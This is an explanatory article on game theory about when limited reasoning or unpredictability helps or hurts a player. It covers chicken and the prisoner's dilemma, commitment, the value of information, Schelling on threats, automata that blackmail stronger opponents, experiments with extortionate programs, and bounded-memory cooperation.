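# When reasoning less, or being hard to predict, helps or hurts a player in a game

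## Background: games, commitment, and two ways a mind can be limited or hidden

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each participant's result depends on what the others choose. The participants, called players, may be people, firms, states or computer programs. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. Much of the theory assumes that players reason without limit, but real players forget, spend time or money on thinking, and stop after a few steps of working out what the other side expects. They also differ in how well an opponent can predict them. Someone deciding alone has nothing to gain from thinking less and no opponent to hide from. In a game, however, limited reasoning and being hard to predict can each change what the other players do, so either can help or hurt.

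### Two small games and a coin

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. Here defecting is always the best response, since it yields 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each, although both would have had 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is still the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

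The game of chicken is named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman, 2013) describes a version in which two players face one large number that needs factoring, or splitting into smaller numbers that multiply to make it. A player who factors the number gets 1. A player who leaves it to the other gets 3, but if neither factors it, both lose 10. Factoring the number is therefore the equivalent of swerving.

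| | Yield | Hold firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| **Hold firm** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

Chicken has two equilibria in which one player yields and the other holds firm, and each player prefers the one in which the other yields. It also has a third, in mixed strategies, where each player picks at random among actions with fixed probabilities. If the opponent yields with probability *p*, holding firm gives an average payoff of 3*p* − 10(1 − *p*), while yielding always gives 1. The two are equal when *p* is 11/13, or about 85 per cent. When both players yield with that probability, neither can do better by changing strategy, and each expects a payoff of 1. About one time in forty, both hold firm and lose 10.

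Unlike these two games, a zero-sum game leaves no room for joint gains or joint losses, because one player's gain is always the other's loss. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin; the first wins a penny if the sides match, and the second wins it if they differ. A player loses if the opponent can foresee their choice, so in equilibrium both players show heads half the time. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has a value, which is an average payoff that the first player can guarantee against any opponent and that the second player can prevent the first from exceeding.

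### Commitment and the leader's advantage

The order of moves matters a great deal in chicken. Suppose one player, the leader, can fix an action in advance, and the other, the follower, sees it before choosing. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. If the leader commits to holding firm, the follower gets 1 by yielding and −10 by holding firm, so the follower yields and the leader gets 3. Conitzer (2016) stresses in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that the leader must be unable to back out and the follower must see the commitment. An announcement alone is not enough in chicken, because a driver who has sworn to hold firm still does better to yield once it is clear that the other driver will not. The economist Thomas Schelling argued from this point that weakness can be a strength in bargaining.

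In the prisoner's dilemma, committing to an action does not help a player. If the leader commits to cooperating, the follower's best response is to defect, which leaves the leader with 0. Committing to a conditional rule, such as cooperating only with someone bound to do the same, could help if each side can check the other's rule, as programs that read each other's code can.

A leader can also commit to playing each action with a set probability. In Conitzer's example, the leader picks Up or Down and the follower picks Left or Right. The follower gets 1 for answering Up with Left or Down with Right, and otherwise nothing. Up gives the leader 1 if the follower plays Left and 3 if the follower plays Right, while Down gives 0 and 2 respectively. If both move at once, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower plays Left and each gets 1. If the leader commits to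 Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, Right is still the follower's better reply, and the leader's average payoff rises to 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. This payoff approaches 2.5 as the probabilities approach even odds. At exactly even odds the follower is indifferent, and the standard definition, given for example in *Pure or Unstable* (2026), settles such ties in the leader's favour. But if the follower sees which action was drawn before replying, the leader can get no more than 2.

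The difference is starker in matching pennies, where a leader whose coin is visible loses every round, while one who reveals only that each side is equally likely breaks even on average. Committing to odds never hurts the leader if a follower who is indifferent between actions picks the one the leader prefers. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) gives the general result that the leader's highest payoff is at least what the same player could get in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game, even one in which a mediator coordinates the players' random choices.

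### Three limits on reasoning

A limited reasoner is a player who has bounded memory, computing power or depth of reasoning about others, or whose payoff falls as they use more of these. These limits have different effects, and theorists model them with different tools.

The usual model of bounded memory is the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for a prisoner's dilemma that the same two players repeat many times, needs only two states. The machine, which cannot count rounds, starts in a state in which it cooperates and after each round moves to the state that matches the opponent's last action.

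Other models allow any computation but deduct an amount for it from the player's reward in the game. In the early version, which Seeman credits to the economist Ariel Rubinstein, the player loses some reward for each state of the automaton. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass later let players choose among general-purpose programs, with a deduction that depends on the programs and on the problem before them. In one of Seeman's examples, the first player in the factoring game has an ordinary computer that cannot do the factoring, which amounts to an infinite deduction. The second has a quantum computer and can factor with no deduction. In the only remaining equilibrium, the first player holds firm, having no alternative, and receives 3.

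A player with a good memory and a fast computer may still reason only shallowly about the opponent's thinking. The level-*k* model describes this limit. As defined in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020), a level-0 player does not reason about the opponent at all and, in most versions, picks each action with equal probability. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy model, each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels.

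In Chicken, a player who reasons more deeply can do worse than a shallower opponent. Against a level-0 player, holding firm has an average payoff of (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5, so level 1 yields. Level 2 expects level 1 to yield and holds firm, and level 3 expects level 2 to hold firm and yields. When levels 2 and 3 meet, the level-3 player predicts the opponent correctly but gets 1, while the level-2 player gets 3. Two level-2 players each lose 10, because both are sure that the other will yield. In the prisoner's dilemma, every level from 1 upwards defects, so deeper reasoning makes no difference.

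In these models, players stop reasoning at a certain depth but make no errors. Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that another tradition treats limited rationality as error. In quantal response, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(λ*u*), where *u* is the action's expected payoff and λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the player chooses each action with equal probability, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. Mistakes that lose more payoff are therefore less common. In *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, Evans and Prokopenko (2021) combine both ideas in a model where the resources for reasoning shrink with each step, so errors become more likely the deeper a player reasons. They also describe work by Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta in which players choose their depth, continuing only while another step seems worth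 the effort.

### Three sources of unpredictability

A player is unpredictable to the extent that an opponent who studies them still cannot tell what they will do. Unpredictability also has several sources, which differ in practice by what an opponent would need to overcome them.

When a player uses private random draws, the opponent may know the player's whole decision rule and still know only the odds. Neither more study nor more computing power helps unless the opponent can see the draw itself. When the player's reasoning is hidden, the player may follow a definite rule, but the opponent cannot see the rule or the facts that feed into it. Access to the player's thoughts or source code would remove this uncertainty. Lastly, a player's behaviour may be visible but too complex for the opponent to compute in time. A faster computer can solve that problem, but Evans and Prokopenko point to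 a line of work, going back to Michael Rabin in 1957, on games in which no computer program can calculate the best response.

Limited reasoning and unpredictability are separate properties, and a limited reasoner is often easy to predict. Seeman's player with the ordinary computer is severely limited and completely predictable, and this predictability makes the other player do the work. Similarly, an opponent who knows a player to be level 1 knows what that player will do in chicken. Strong reasoners can be predictable too. Everyone knows that a perfect reasoner will defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Randomising takes hardly any intelligence, since anyone with a coin can play matching pennies perfectly. Error is the main case in which a limit makes behaviour harder to predict, though an opponent who has estimated λ still knows the odds.

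### When knowing more does harm

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for someone deciding alone. Suppose the world is in an unknown state *k*, and a source sends signal *s* with probability π(*s*|*k*). A second source is a garbling of the first if adding noise to the first reproduces it. In symbols, π′(*s*′|*k*) = Σ π(*s*|*k*) Q(*s*′|*s*), where the sum runs over the signals *s* and the noise Q does not depend on the state. Blackwell proved that the first source is at least as good as the second in every one-person decision if and only if the second is a garbling of the first (restated in Lehrer and Rosenberg, *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, 2003). In particular, free information never lowers a lone decision-maker's expected payoff, because the decision-maker can always ignore it.

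That argument fails in games. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) retells a small example from Bruno Bassan and colleagues. Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 guesses the colour aloud, and then player 2 guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, player 2 does best to name the colour player 1 didn't, and each gets $3 on average. When both know it, both name the true colour and each gets $2, so both are worse off for knowing.

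| Who knows the colour | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Player 1 only, and player 2 is aware of it | 2 | 2 |
| Player 1 only, in secret | 6 | 0 |
| Player 2 only | 1 | 4 |

The third row matters most. Only player 1 has learned the colour, and this loses player 1 a dollar because player 2 now copies the guess instead of opposing it. Player 1 can't recover the dollar by promising to ignore the colour and guess blindly, because player 2 would have no reason to believe the promise. If player 2 did believe it and went back to naming the opposite colour, player 1 could name the true one and take $6. Player 1's ignorance had served as a commitment to guess blindly, and learning the colour removed that commitment. In the fourth row, player 2 doesn't suspect that player 1 knows the colour, and the same knowledge doubles player 1's payoff.

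*The Positive Value of Information* (Neyman, 1991) gives a general explanation of why having more information can hurt a player. The classical examples compare two different games, because the other players also learn that the player knows more, and their awareness causes the harm. If both situations are part of a single larger game and only one player's information improves, that player cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

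Economists have found the effect in several settings. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, studied a market in which traders hold claims to corn that pay out only under certain future conditions. A trader who privately learns what is coming can profit a good deal by selling claims that will prove worthless at the old prices. When everyone learns it before trading opens, prices adjust at once. Risk-averse traders with unequal holdings then lose the chance to insure each other, and would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet. This result concerns public news in a large market, where no single trader influences prices. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, studied the question in games, with an outsider who knows something relevant to the players and can steer them towards chosen outcomes by what he tells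 them. Lehrer and Rosenberg cite that work for the observation that players may prefer to do without relevant information.

Information about an opponent's move can hurt in the same way. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of two firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production is free. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing, the first makes 6 and the second's best response is to make 3. The first firm then earns 18 and the second earns 9, which is 7 less than it earned without the information.

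Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, show that a player who knows more than a rival about the underlying economic conditions may earn less, because he may face more uncertainty about what the rival will do.

These effects don't occur in every game. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of games in which more information benefits all the players. Lehrer and Rosenberg note that in zero-sum games, a player's equilibrium payoff cannot fall when that player learns more. The argument that a player can ignore extra information applies again in zero-sum games, because a player's equilibrium payoff is what the player can guarantee against any opponent, including one who knows exactly what the player has learned.

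Thinking is much like receiving information. The factors of a number are fixed before anyone computes them, and a faster computer only lets its owner find and use them. *Ability and knowledge* (Gossner, 2010) proves that giving players more strategies is formally equivalent to giving them more information. So extra ability can hurt a player, just as extra knowledge can. If Seeman's first player openly receives a quantum computer too, chicken regains all three of its equilibria, and in two of them that player gets 1 instead of 3. Seeman concludes that the player would refuse the machine as a gift. This conclusion depends on judging each situation by its worst equilibrium, because the outcome that gives the player 3 is still possible after the upgrade, but the player can no longer count on it.

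## The case that limits give leverage over a stronger opponent

In Seeman's factoring game, the player with the slower computer does well because the other player knows that pressure won't make that player factor the number. Thomas Schelling made a similar argument about threats half a century earlier in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), which argues that being rational is not always an advantage in a conflict, particularly if the other side knows you are rational.

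### Threats that don't get through

Schelling treats rationality as a collection of separate abilities, such as calculating correctly, receiving messages and controlling one's own actions. Lacking just one of these can protect a person from threats. A threat works by making its target expect harm for refusing. If the target cannot hear the threat, follow its logic or comply, the threat fails, and a threatener who knows this has little reason to make it.

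Schelling compares the difficulty of threatening Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister who nationalised his country's oil industry in 1951, to that of threatening a small child or a dog. He also reports, second hand, that patients in mental hospitals often seem to cultivate a carelessness about injury that makes disciplinary threats useless. Some of his other examples don't involve intelligence. Under a secret ballot, voters cannot prove how they voted, so nobody can usefully threaten them over their vote. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates, which may have protected people the pirates would otherwise have threatened.

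A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how severe a limit must be to protect the player who has it. Suppose a threatener gains *g* if the target concedes and loses *c* by carrying out a threat that the target ignores. If the target concedes with probability *q*, the threat is worth making only when *qg* > (1 − *q*)*c*. With *g* = 3 and *c* = 10, *q* must exceed 10/13, or about 77 per cent. If the target would give in to any threat they understood, but has only a 70 per cent chance of understanding this one, the threatener can expect 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.9 and does better to stay silent.

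The condition assumes that the threatener is bound to carry out the threat. A bluffer avoids the cost *c*, but a target who recognises the bluff has no reason to concede.

Schelling derives a condition of the same form and shows that a threatener can get around the target's limit by committing to a chance of punishment instead of a certainty. Suppose the target gets 0 by conceding, 1 by defying the threat without punishment, and −10 if punished. A target who understands the threat will concede once the chance of punishment is above 1/11. At that level, the threatener loses only 10/11 on average if the target ignores the threat, and *q* needs to exceed only 10/43, or about 23 per cent. The target with a 70 per cent chance of understanding is no longer safe. This calculation assumes that small threats are as likely to fail as large ones. Schelling finds that more plausible when the cause of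 failure is a breakdown in communication than when the threatener has misjudged what the target wants.

### Gaining ability and losing by it

A player's limits can also lead others to take on its work or expenses. Schelling (1956) observes in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a government unable to collect taxes or organise its own defence may receive help that it would not get if it could manage alone. He later used Arthur Smithies's term "coercive deficiency" for a deliberate version, in which an agency spends its annual budget so early in the year that others have to give it more money.

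The factoring game works this way, although a faster computer harms the limited player only if the players end up in one of the equilibria it adds. The harm in Seeman's second example doesn't depend on that condition. In this game, player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **Down** | 3, 1 | −1, −1 |

Down is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 knows this and picks Left, so player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. Now suppose player 1 receives a subsidy of 2 for playing Up, or the computing needed to play Up becomes cheaper by 2.

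| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Down** | 3, 1 | −1, −1 |

Up is now always better for player 1, and player 2 responds with Right. This is the only equilibrium, and player 1's payoff has fallen from 3 to 0 even though none of their payoffs in the table has decreased. Before the subsidy, player 2 had to play Left because player 1 was certain to play Down. If player 1 could collect the subsidy without player 2 finding out, player 2 would keep playing Left and player 1 would get 4.

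Seeman uses the same reasoning to explain free riding. Two students share an assignment of ten questions, which they must solve in order and cannot exchange before the deadline. Each student gets a point for every question that at least one of them solves. The stronger student loses 0.1 points in effort for each question they solve. The weaker student loses 0.1 for each of the first seven but 1.1 for each one after that, and so will never solve more than seven. The stronger student gets 9 by solving everything and only 7 by relying on the partner, so the stronger student does all the work and the weaker one gets 10 for doing nothing. If the weaker student improved to match the stronger, there would be a second equilibrium in which the improved student does all the work and gets 9. Improving therefore offers the weaker student no gain and risks a small loss, which depends, as in the factoring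 game, on which equilibrium the students reach.

If weakness is an advantage, stronger players have a reason to imitate it. In a model by the economist Michael Spence, job applicants use education to show employers how able they are. Seeman adapts the model so that people hide their ability instead. In Seeman's version, a school wants its moderate and fast students in an honours class and its slow students in a regular class, but it cannot tell them apart. It sets a test of ten questions and puts anyone who answers seven or more in the honours class. To encourage effort, it lets students skip an hour of class, worth 1 to them, for each question they answer.

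The first six answers take no effort. After that, each answer takes a slow student 1.1 units of effort, a moderate student 0.5 and a fast student 0.2. Each answer is worth 1, and passing either class is worth 100. Students can pass the regular class without effort, but passing the honours class takes a slow student 100 units of effort, a moderate student 7 and a fast student 3. A moderate student who answers all ten questions and passes the honours class gets 10 − 2 + 100 − 7 = 101. Stopping at six answers and passing the regular class gives 6 + 100 = 106. The moderate students therefore pass themselves off as slow, while the fast students narrowly prefer the honours class, which gives them 106.2 rather than 106. The school never discovers its mistake, because nobody in the honours class fails.

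This result depends on the size of the reward. With Seeman's numbers, if the school raised the reward for each answer above 2.25, the moderate students would answer everything, while the slow students would still stop at six. Pretending works here because the school knows too little about how hard answering is for its students to set a better reward.

### A simple machine against an unlimited opponent

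In Seeman's factoring game, both players know from the start what the limited player can do. In a repeated game, an opponent can also learn this by experiment. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, study a repeated game in which one player must use a finite automaton and the other can use any strategy. They require the automaton to be connected, meaning the opponent can always steer it from any state to any other. They prove that the unbounded player then has a dominant strategy, one that is best against every connected automaton.

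In outline, the unbounded player experiments until the machine's behaviour is clear enough, then keeps playing the best response to it. Payoffs are averages over an endless game, so losses during the learning period don't affect the result. But the limited player, who chooses the automaton, can predict how the opponent will eventually respond to each machine and pick the one whose best response suits them most. This puts the limited player in the position of the leader in a Stackelberg game. Gilboa and Samet call the result "blackmail" and subtitled their paper "The Tyranny of the Weak".

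Suppose the game of chicken from the factoring example is repeated many times, and a player uses a single-state machine that always holds firm. Once the unbounded player recognises the pattern, their best response is to yield in every round. The machine's owner then gets 3 per round and the unbounded player gets 1.

The learning period matters if the game is short. If the unbounded player tests the machine by holding firm in five of the first hundred rounds, the owner averages 2.35 over those hundred rounds and the unbounded player 0.45. The owner does better than someone who yields every time, as long as the two sides collide in fewer than 2/13 (about 15 per cent) of the rounds. An unbounded player could also try to hold firm forever, but the opponent might hope to wear that player down, which is impossible with a one-state machine.

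The word "blackmail" fits the repeated prisoner's dilemma even better. The following machine, again invented for illustration, starts in state 1.

| State | Machine's action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Cooperate | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Cooperate | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | Defect | 1 | 4 |

With the payoffs used earlier, the opponent's best response is to cooperate in every round, even though the machine defects in every third round. Always cooperating gives the opponent 0, 2 and 2 every three rounds, an average of 1.33. Always defecting gives an average of 1, as does defecting only in state 2. Defecting only in state 3 gives 0, 2, 3 and 0, an average of 1.25. When the opponent always cooperates, the machine's owner averages 2.33, more than the 2 each side would get from steady mutual cooperation.

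Gilboa and Samet require the automaton to be connected to rule out what Fortnow and Whang call vengeful strategies in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*. One machine might punish its opponent forever for cooperating in the first round, and another might punish it forever for defecting. No opening move is safe against both, so no strategy can be best against every machine. Fortnow and Whang allow such machines by giving the unbounded player a grace period and comparing its strategy only with others that made the same moves during that period.

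They also show how slow the learning can be. One of their machines for the prisoner's dilemma defects until the opponent plays a particular sequence of moves, then starts to cooperate. If the machine has *n* states, an opponent may need more than 2^(*n*−1) rounds to find the sequence. With 21 states, that is over a million rounds. Fortnow and Whang describe a somewhat more powerful limited player that is even harder to deal with. It is a program that runs in a reasonable amount of time, and no other program ever gets close to the best possible result against it in the prisoner's dilemma.

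These results also limit when blackmail can work. The automaton's owner profits only once the opponent has found the best response, so a machine that is very hard to work out is poorly suited to blackmail. The game must also offer some joint gain to exploit, since in a repeated zero-sum game the unbounded player can hold the owner to what the owner could have guaranteed anyway.

### People against a fixed program

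Two groups of experimenters have had people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against programs that resemble the blackmailing machine. The programs used strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson had discovered, in which the probability of cooperating depends only on what happened in the previous round. The extortionate strategies give the opponent a reason to cooperate in every round, but the program gets most of the benefit.

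In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students play 60 rounds each, some against extortionate programs and some against generous ones that let the human come out ahead. The students did not know they were playing against a computer. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones. The students cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds against the extortionate programs and in 68 per cent against the generous ones.

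Students lost money by refusing to cooperate. Against the more demanding extortionate program, a student who cooperated ten percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. The theory predicts that a payoff-maximising opponent will give in to extortion, but many of these people wanted something besides money. More than half of all the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

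Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the students had also lacked time and information. They repeated the experiment with 256 students, varying the number of rounds and whether the students knew the opponent was a computer. Mutual cooperation paid each side 3 per round, and mutual defection paid 1. The extortionate program cooperated only if the human had just cooperated, and even then only 54 or 69 per cent of the time, depending on its own last move. Against a human who always cooperated, it would average 3.73 per round and the human 1.91.

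Extortion earned more than generosity when students played 500 rounds and knew their opponent was a computer. The extortionate program averaged 2.94 per round and the generous one 2.26. Students' cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56 per cent in the first hundred rounds to 76 per cent in the last hundred. Over the last 60 rounds the program averaged 3.13, more than steady mutual cooperation would have earned it. With only 60 rounds, the two programs did equally well against students who knew this. When students did not know, the generous program earned more, even over 500 rounds.

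The experiment supports the idea that a fixed rule gives leverage when the opponent recognises it and has time to adjust. It does not fully separate two explanations for the effect of telling people about the computer. They may have realised that it would never give way, or they may have cared less about being treated unfairly by a machine. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether people would respond the same way to a human who followed a fixed strategy.

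### When a limit gives leverage

The argument works only if the limit is visible, hard to undo, and faced by an opponent who can still respond to it.

If the threatener does not notice that the target can't understand a threat, the threatener may commit to it anyway, and then both sides lose. Schelling adds that a target who is out of town may discourage a threat that nobody has yet made, but being away doesn't help once the other side has committed to the threat. In negotiations by letter, a party who is out of reach has an advantage only if the other side knows it.

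People can fake a limit, as the moderate students in Seeman's school do, which complicates visibility. Schelling remarks that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate person. A man at the door who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Leaders who try to frighten other states by looking irrational, a tactic known as the madman theory, have the same problem being believed.

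Schelling's example of a house sale shows why the limit must also be hard to undo. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price goes any higher. The seller now has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller may be able to remove the limit by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A buyer's agent who may spend only $16,000, and whose board cannot meet again for months, is in a stronger position.

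The factoring game has the same weakness. The player who owns the quantum computer would like to lend it to the other player, so that the other could do the factoring. Seeman's limited player would refuse the loan, but refusing once may not be enough. If the offer stays open until the last moment and the owner still has not factored the number, the limited player does better to borrow the computer and get 1 than to lose 10. To keep the advantage, the limited player needs a way to make the refusal final.

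Finally, the opponent must be able to act on what they know. If neither player in the factoring game can factor the number, both lose 10. Two drivers who have each thrown away the steering wheel will collide even if they see each other clearly. Schelling says that a successful commitment leaves the other side with the last clear chance to avoid disaster, a phrase he takes from accident law. Limited reasoning does not let a player control who has that chance, and an opponent who has already committed may no longer have it.

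### Does a rock win at chicken?

In the online discussion *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, one commenter illustrates how limits can give leverage by pointing out that a rock resting on the accelerator can beat any intelligent driver at chicken. Another replies that the rock wins because it is indifferent between all outcomes and so has nothing to lose, and that its stupidity is irrelevant. The first commenter answers that one could equally well describe the rock as having the game's normal payoffs but no ability to pursue them, because its behaviour would be the same either way. A further reply is that "winning" implies preferences, which a rock doesn't have.

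The objection holds for rocks but not for Seeman's player, who loses 10 in a crash, just as the opponent does, and still gets 3 in equilibrium. It also does not apply to a human driver who panics or has slow reactions, as another participant in the discussion notes. These players have plenty to lose, but as with the rock, the opponent cannot get them to yield.

Still, the example shows that the advantage doesn't require stupidity, since a brilliant driver with a jammed steering wheel has the same advantage as a rock or a slow thinker. Limited reasoning helps in these games by serving as a commitment, so a player who can reliably commit in another way can get the same benefit without giving up any ability. For a player who has no other way to commit, a real limit may be more convincing than an announcement.

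Unlike a rock, a player who imitates one is worse off if the commitment fails. The commenter who introduced the rock warns that making yourself dumber on purpose has the same difficulties as other ways of committing in advance. With the factoring game's payoffs, giving up the ability to factor is better than factoring the number only if the chance that the opponent will notice and respond is above 11/13, the same threshold as for holding firm in chicken.

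## The case that limited reasoning makes cooperation possible

When a player wins a game of chicken because of limited reasoning, the opponent does worse. But when two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, limited reasoning can benefit both. Players without such limits follow a chain of reasoning that leads them to defect in every round, and the limits can interrupt that chain.

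### Counting back from the last round

Suppose two players know that they will play exactly ten rounds, with the payoffs used earlier: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one defects. In round 10 there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. Both can foresee this in round 9. Nothing they do then will change what happens in round 10, so cooperating earns no later reward and they defect in round 9 too. The same argument applies to round 8, and so on back to round 1. Solving a game from its end in this way is called backward induction. Each player finishes with 10 points, when both could have had 20 by cooperating throughout.

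The conclusion holds even without the great confidence in the other player's reasoning that the argument seems to need. Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that every equilibrium of this game leads to constant defection. If a supposed equilibrium included some cooperation, there would be a last round in which a player might cooperate. That player could gain a point by defecting in that round instead, and the partner couldn't punish this because both were already going to defect in all the later rounds.

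People don't play like this. *Three steps ahead* (Heller, 2015) describes an experiment by Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker in which pairs played ten rounds. They usually cooperated for the first six and began defecting only in the last four. Once either player had defected, both almost always defected for the rest of the game.

### Machines that lose count

One explanation is that the players cannot keep track of enough to defect at the right moment. Modelling the players as finite automata, the simple machines introduced earlier, makes this idea precise. Against a partner who always cooperates, a machine receives the same input in every round, so if it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same loop forever. To cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, it therefore needs a different state for each round, or ten in all.

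A two-state machine usually called "grim" cooperates until its partner defects, then defects forever. If both players use grim in the ten-round game and neither may use more than nine states, full cooperation is an equilibrium because neither can gain by switching machines. A nine-state machine that defects at all against grim must do so by round 9. Defecting first in round 9 yields 3 and then 1 in the last two rounds, which is no better than the 2 and 2 from continuing to cooperate, and defecting sooner is worse. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, covers the same range of machine sizes using tit-for-tat.

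*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), a three-page paper by Abraham Neyman, goes much further. Let *T* be the number of rounds, and let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the most states that each player's machine may have. For every positive whole number *k*, there is a length *T*₀ such that, whenever *T* ≥ *T*₀ and

*T*^(1/*k*) ≤ min(*m*₁, *m*₂) ≤ max(*m*₁, *m*₂) ≤ *T*^*k*,

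the game has a mixed-strategy equilibrium in which the payoffs are within 1/*k* of those from constant cooperation. With *k* = 10, for example, each player averages at least 1.9 per round in any game that is long enough.

The machines are too small to count the rounds only at the lower end of the range, though people often summarise the theorem as if this were always true. In a game of a thousand rounds, *T*² is already a million states, a thousand times as many as counting requires. Machines of that size could count to the end, but the equilibrium requires them to use their memory for something more urgent.

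The players begin with a string of moves that Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, calls "a password to heaven". Following it uses up the memory that a machine would need to recognise the end of the game and defect there. In a simplified version of how this can work, each player opens with 20 moves chosen by tossing a coin, and from time to time each has to repeat the other's sequence. A player who gets it wrong faces defection in every remaining round. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, and a machine must be in a different state after each one to tell them apart later. A machine of about that size has almost no states left for counting rounds. The player could free some by letting the machine forget a few sequences, but counting gains only one point, in the last round, while a forgotten sequence, if it came up, would lose about a point in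 every round for most of the game.

The opening lowers the players' payoffs only slightly, because 20 moves are a small part of a game with thousands of rounds. Each extra move doubles the memory the opening uses up, so cooperation can survive even when the machines have far more states than the game has rounds.

Cooperation is no longer an equilibrium outcome when the machines are exponentially large. Neyman shows that there is a constant *c* such that, if each machine may have at least *e*^(*cT*) states in a game of *T* rounds, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as for unlimited players. In the prisoner's dilemma, these are the payoffs from constant defection. A machine with 2^*T* − 1 states can store a separate reply to every possible sequence of the partner's moves. That takes 1,023 states for ten rounds and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. An opening sequence of moves long enough to fill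 that much memory would last about as long as the game.

Even for smaller machines, the theorem guarantees only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Two one-state machines that always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever the limit on memory.

### A partner with more memory

A player with slightly more memory than the other may be able to cooperate almost to the end and then defect. This benefits that player but does not necessarily destroy cooperation.

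Suppose one player in a hundred-round game may use at most 97 states and the other has no limit. The limited player uses the grim machine, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game. The unlimited player does the same, except that it always defects in round 100. The limited player would gain by defecting first in round 98 or 99, but a machine with 97 states cannot cooperate for more than 96 rounds and then defect. Defecting in round 97 would bring 3, 1, 1 and 1 over the last four rounds, which is no better than the 2, 2, 2 and 0 from cooperating throughout. The limited player therefore keeps cooperating and averages 1.98 per round, while the unlimited player averages 2.01. With one more state, the limited player could defect in round 98, and this pair of strategies would no longer be an equilibrium.

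Random openings extend the result to much larger machines. In the general theorem, only the smaller machine needs a size limit. If this limit keeps growing with the length of the game, but more slowly than exponentially, some equilibria have payoffs close to full cooperation, however large the other machine is. A late defection does little damage when the player with the smaller machine can't respond by defecting even earlier. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends this kind of result to two-player games in general.

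In some models, players cooperate with even weaker limits on their reasoning. Rubinstein's 1986 paper on automata mentions work by Roy Radner on players who settle for a strategy that is almost a best response. In a hundred-round game between two grim players, defecting at the end raises a player's average payoff by only 0.01, so anyone who ignores gains that small will cooperate throughout. Heller cites a result by David Kreps and colleagues that if one player thinks the other might be committed to tit-for-tat, both cooperate until the last few rounds, even if neither player's reasoning is limited at all.

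Neyman's equilibrium is more vulnerable to mistakes. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that cooperation in models of this kind usually depends on a pattern of play so complex that following it uses up the machine's capacity, and that the pattern breaks down when there is noise. In the simplified opening above, one misread move would set off permanent defection. The theorem is therefore a poor description of how people cooperate, and the subjects in Selten and Stoecker's experiment did so without needing a password.

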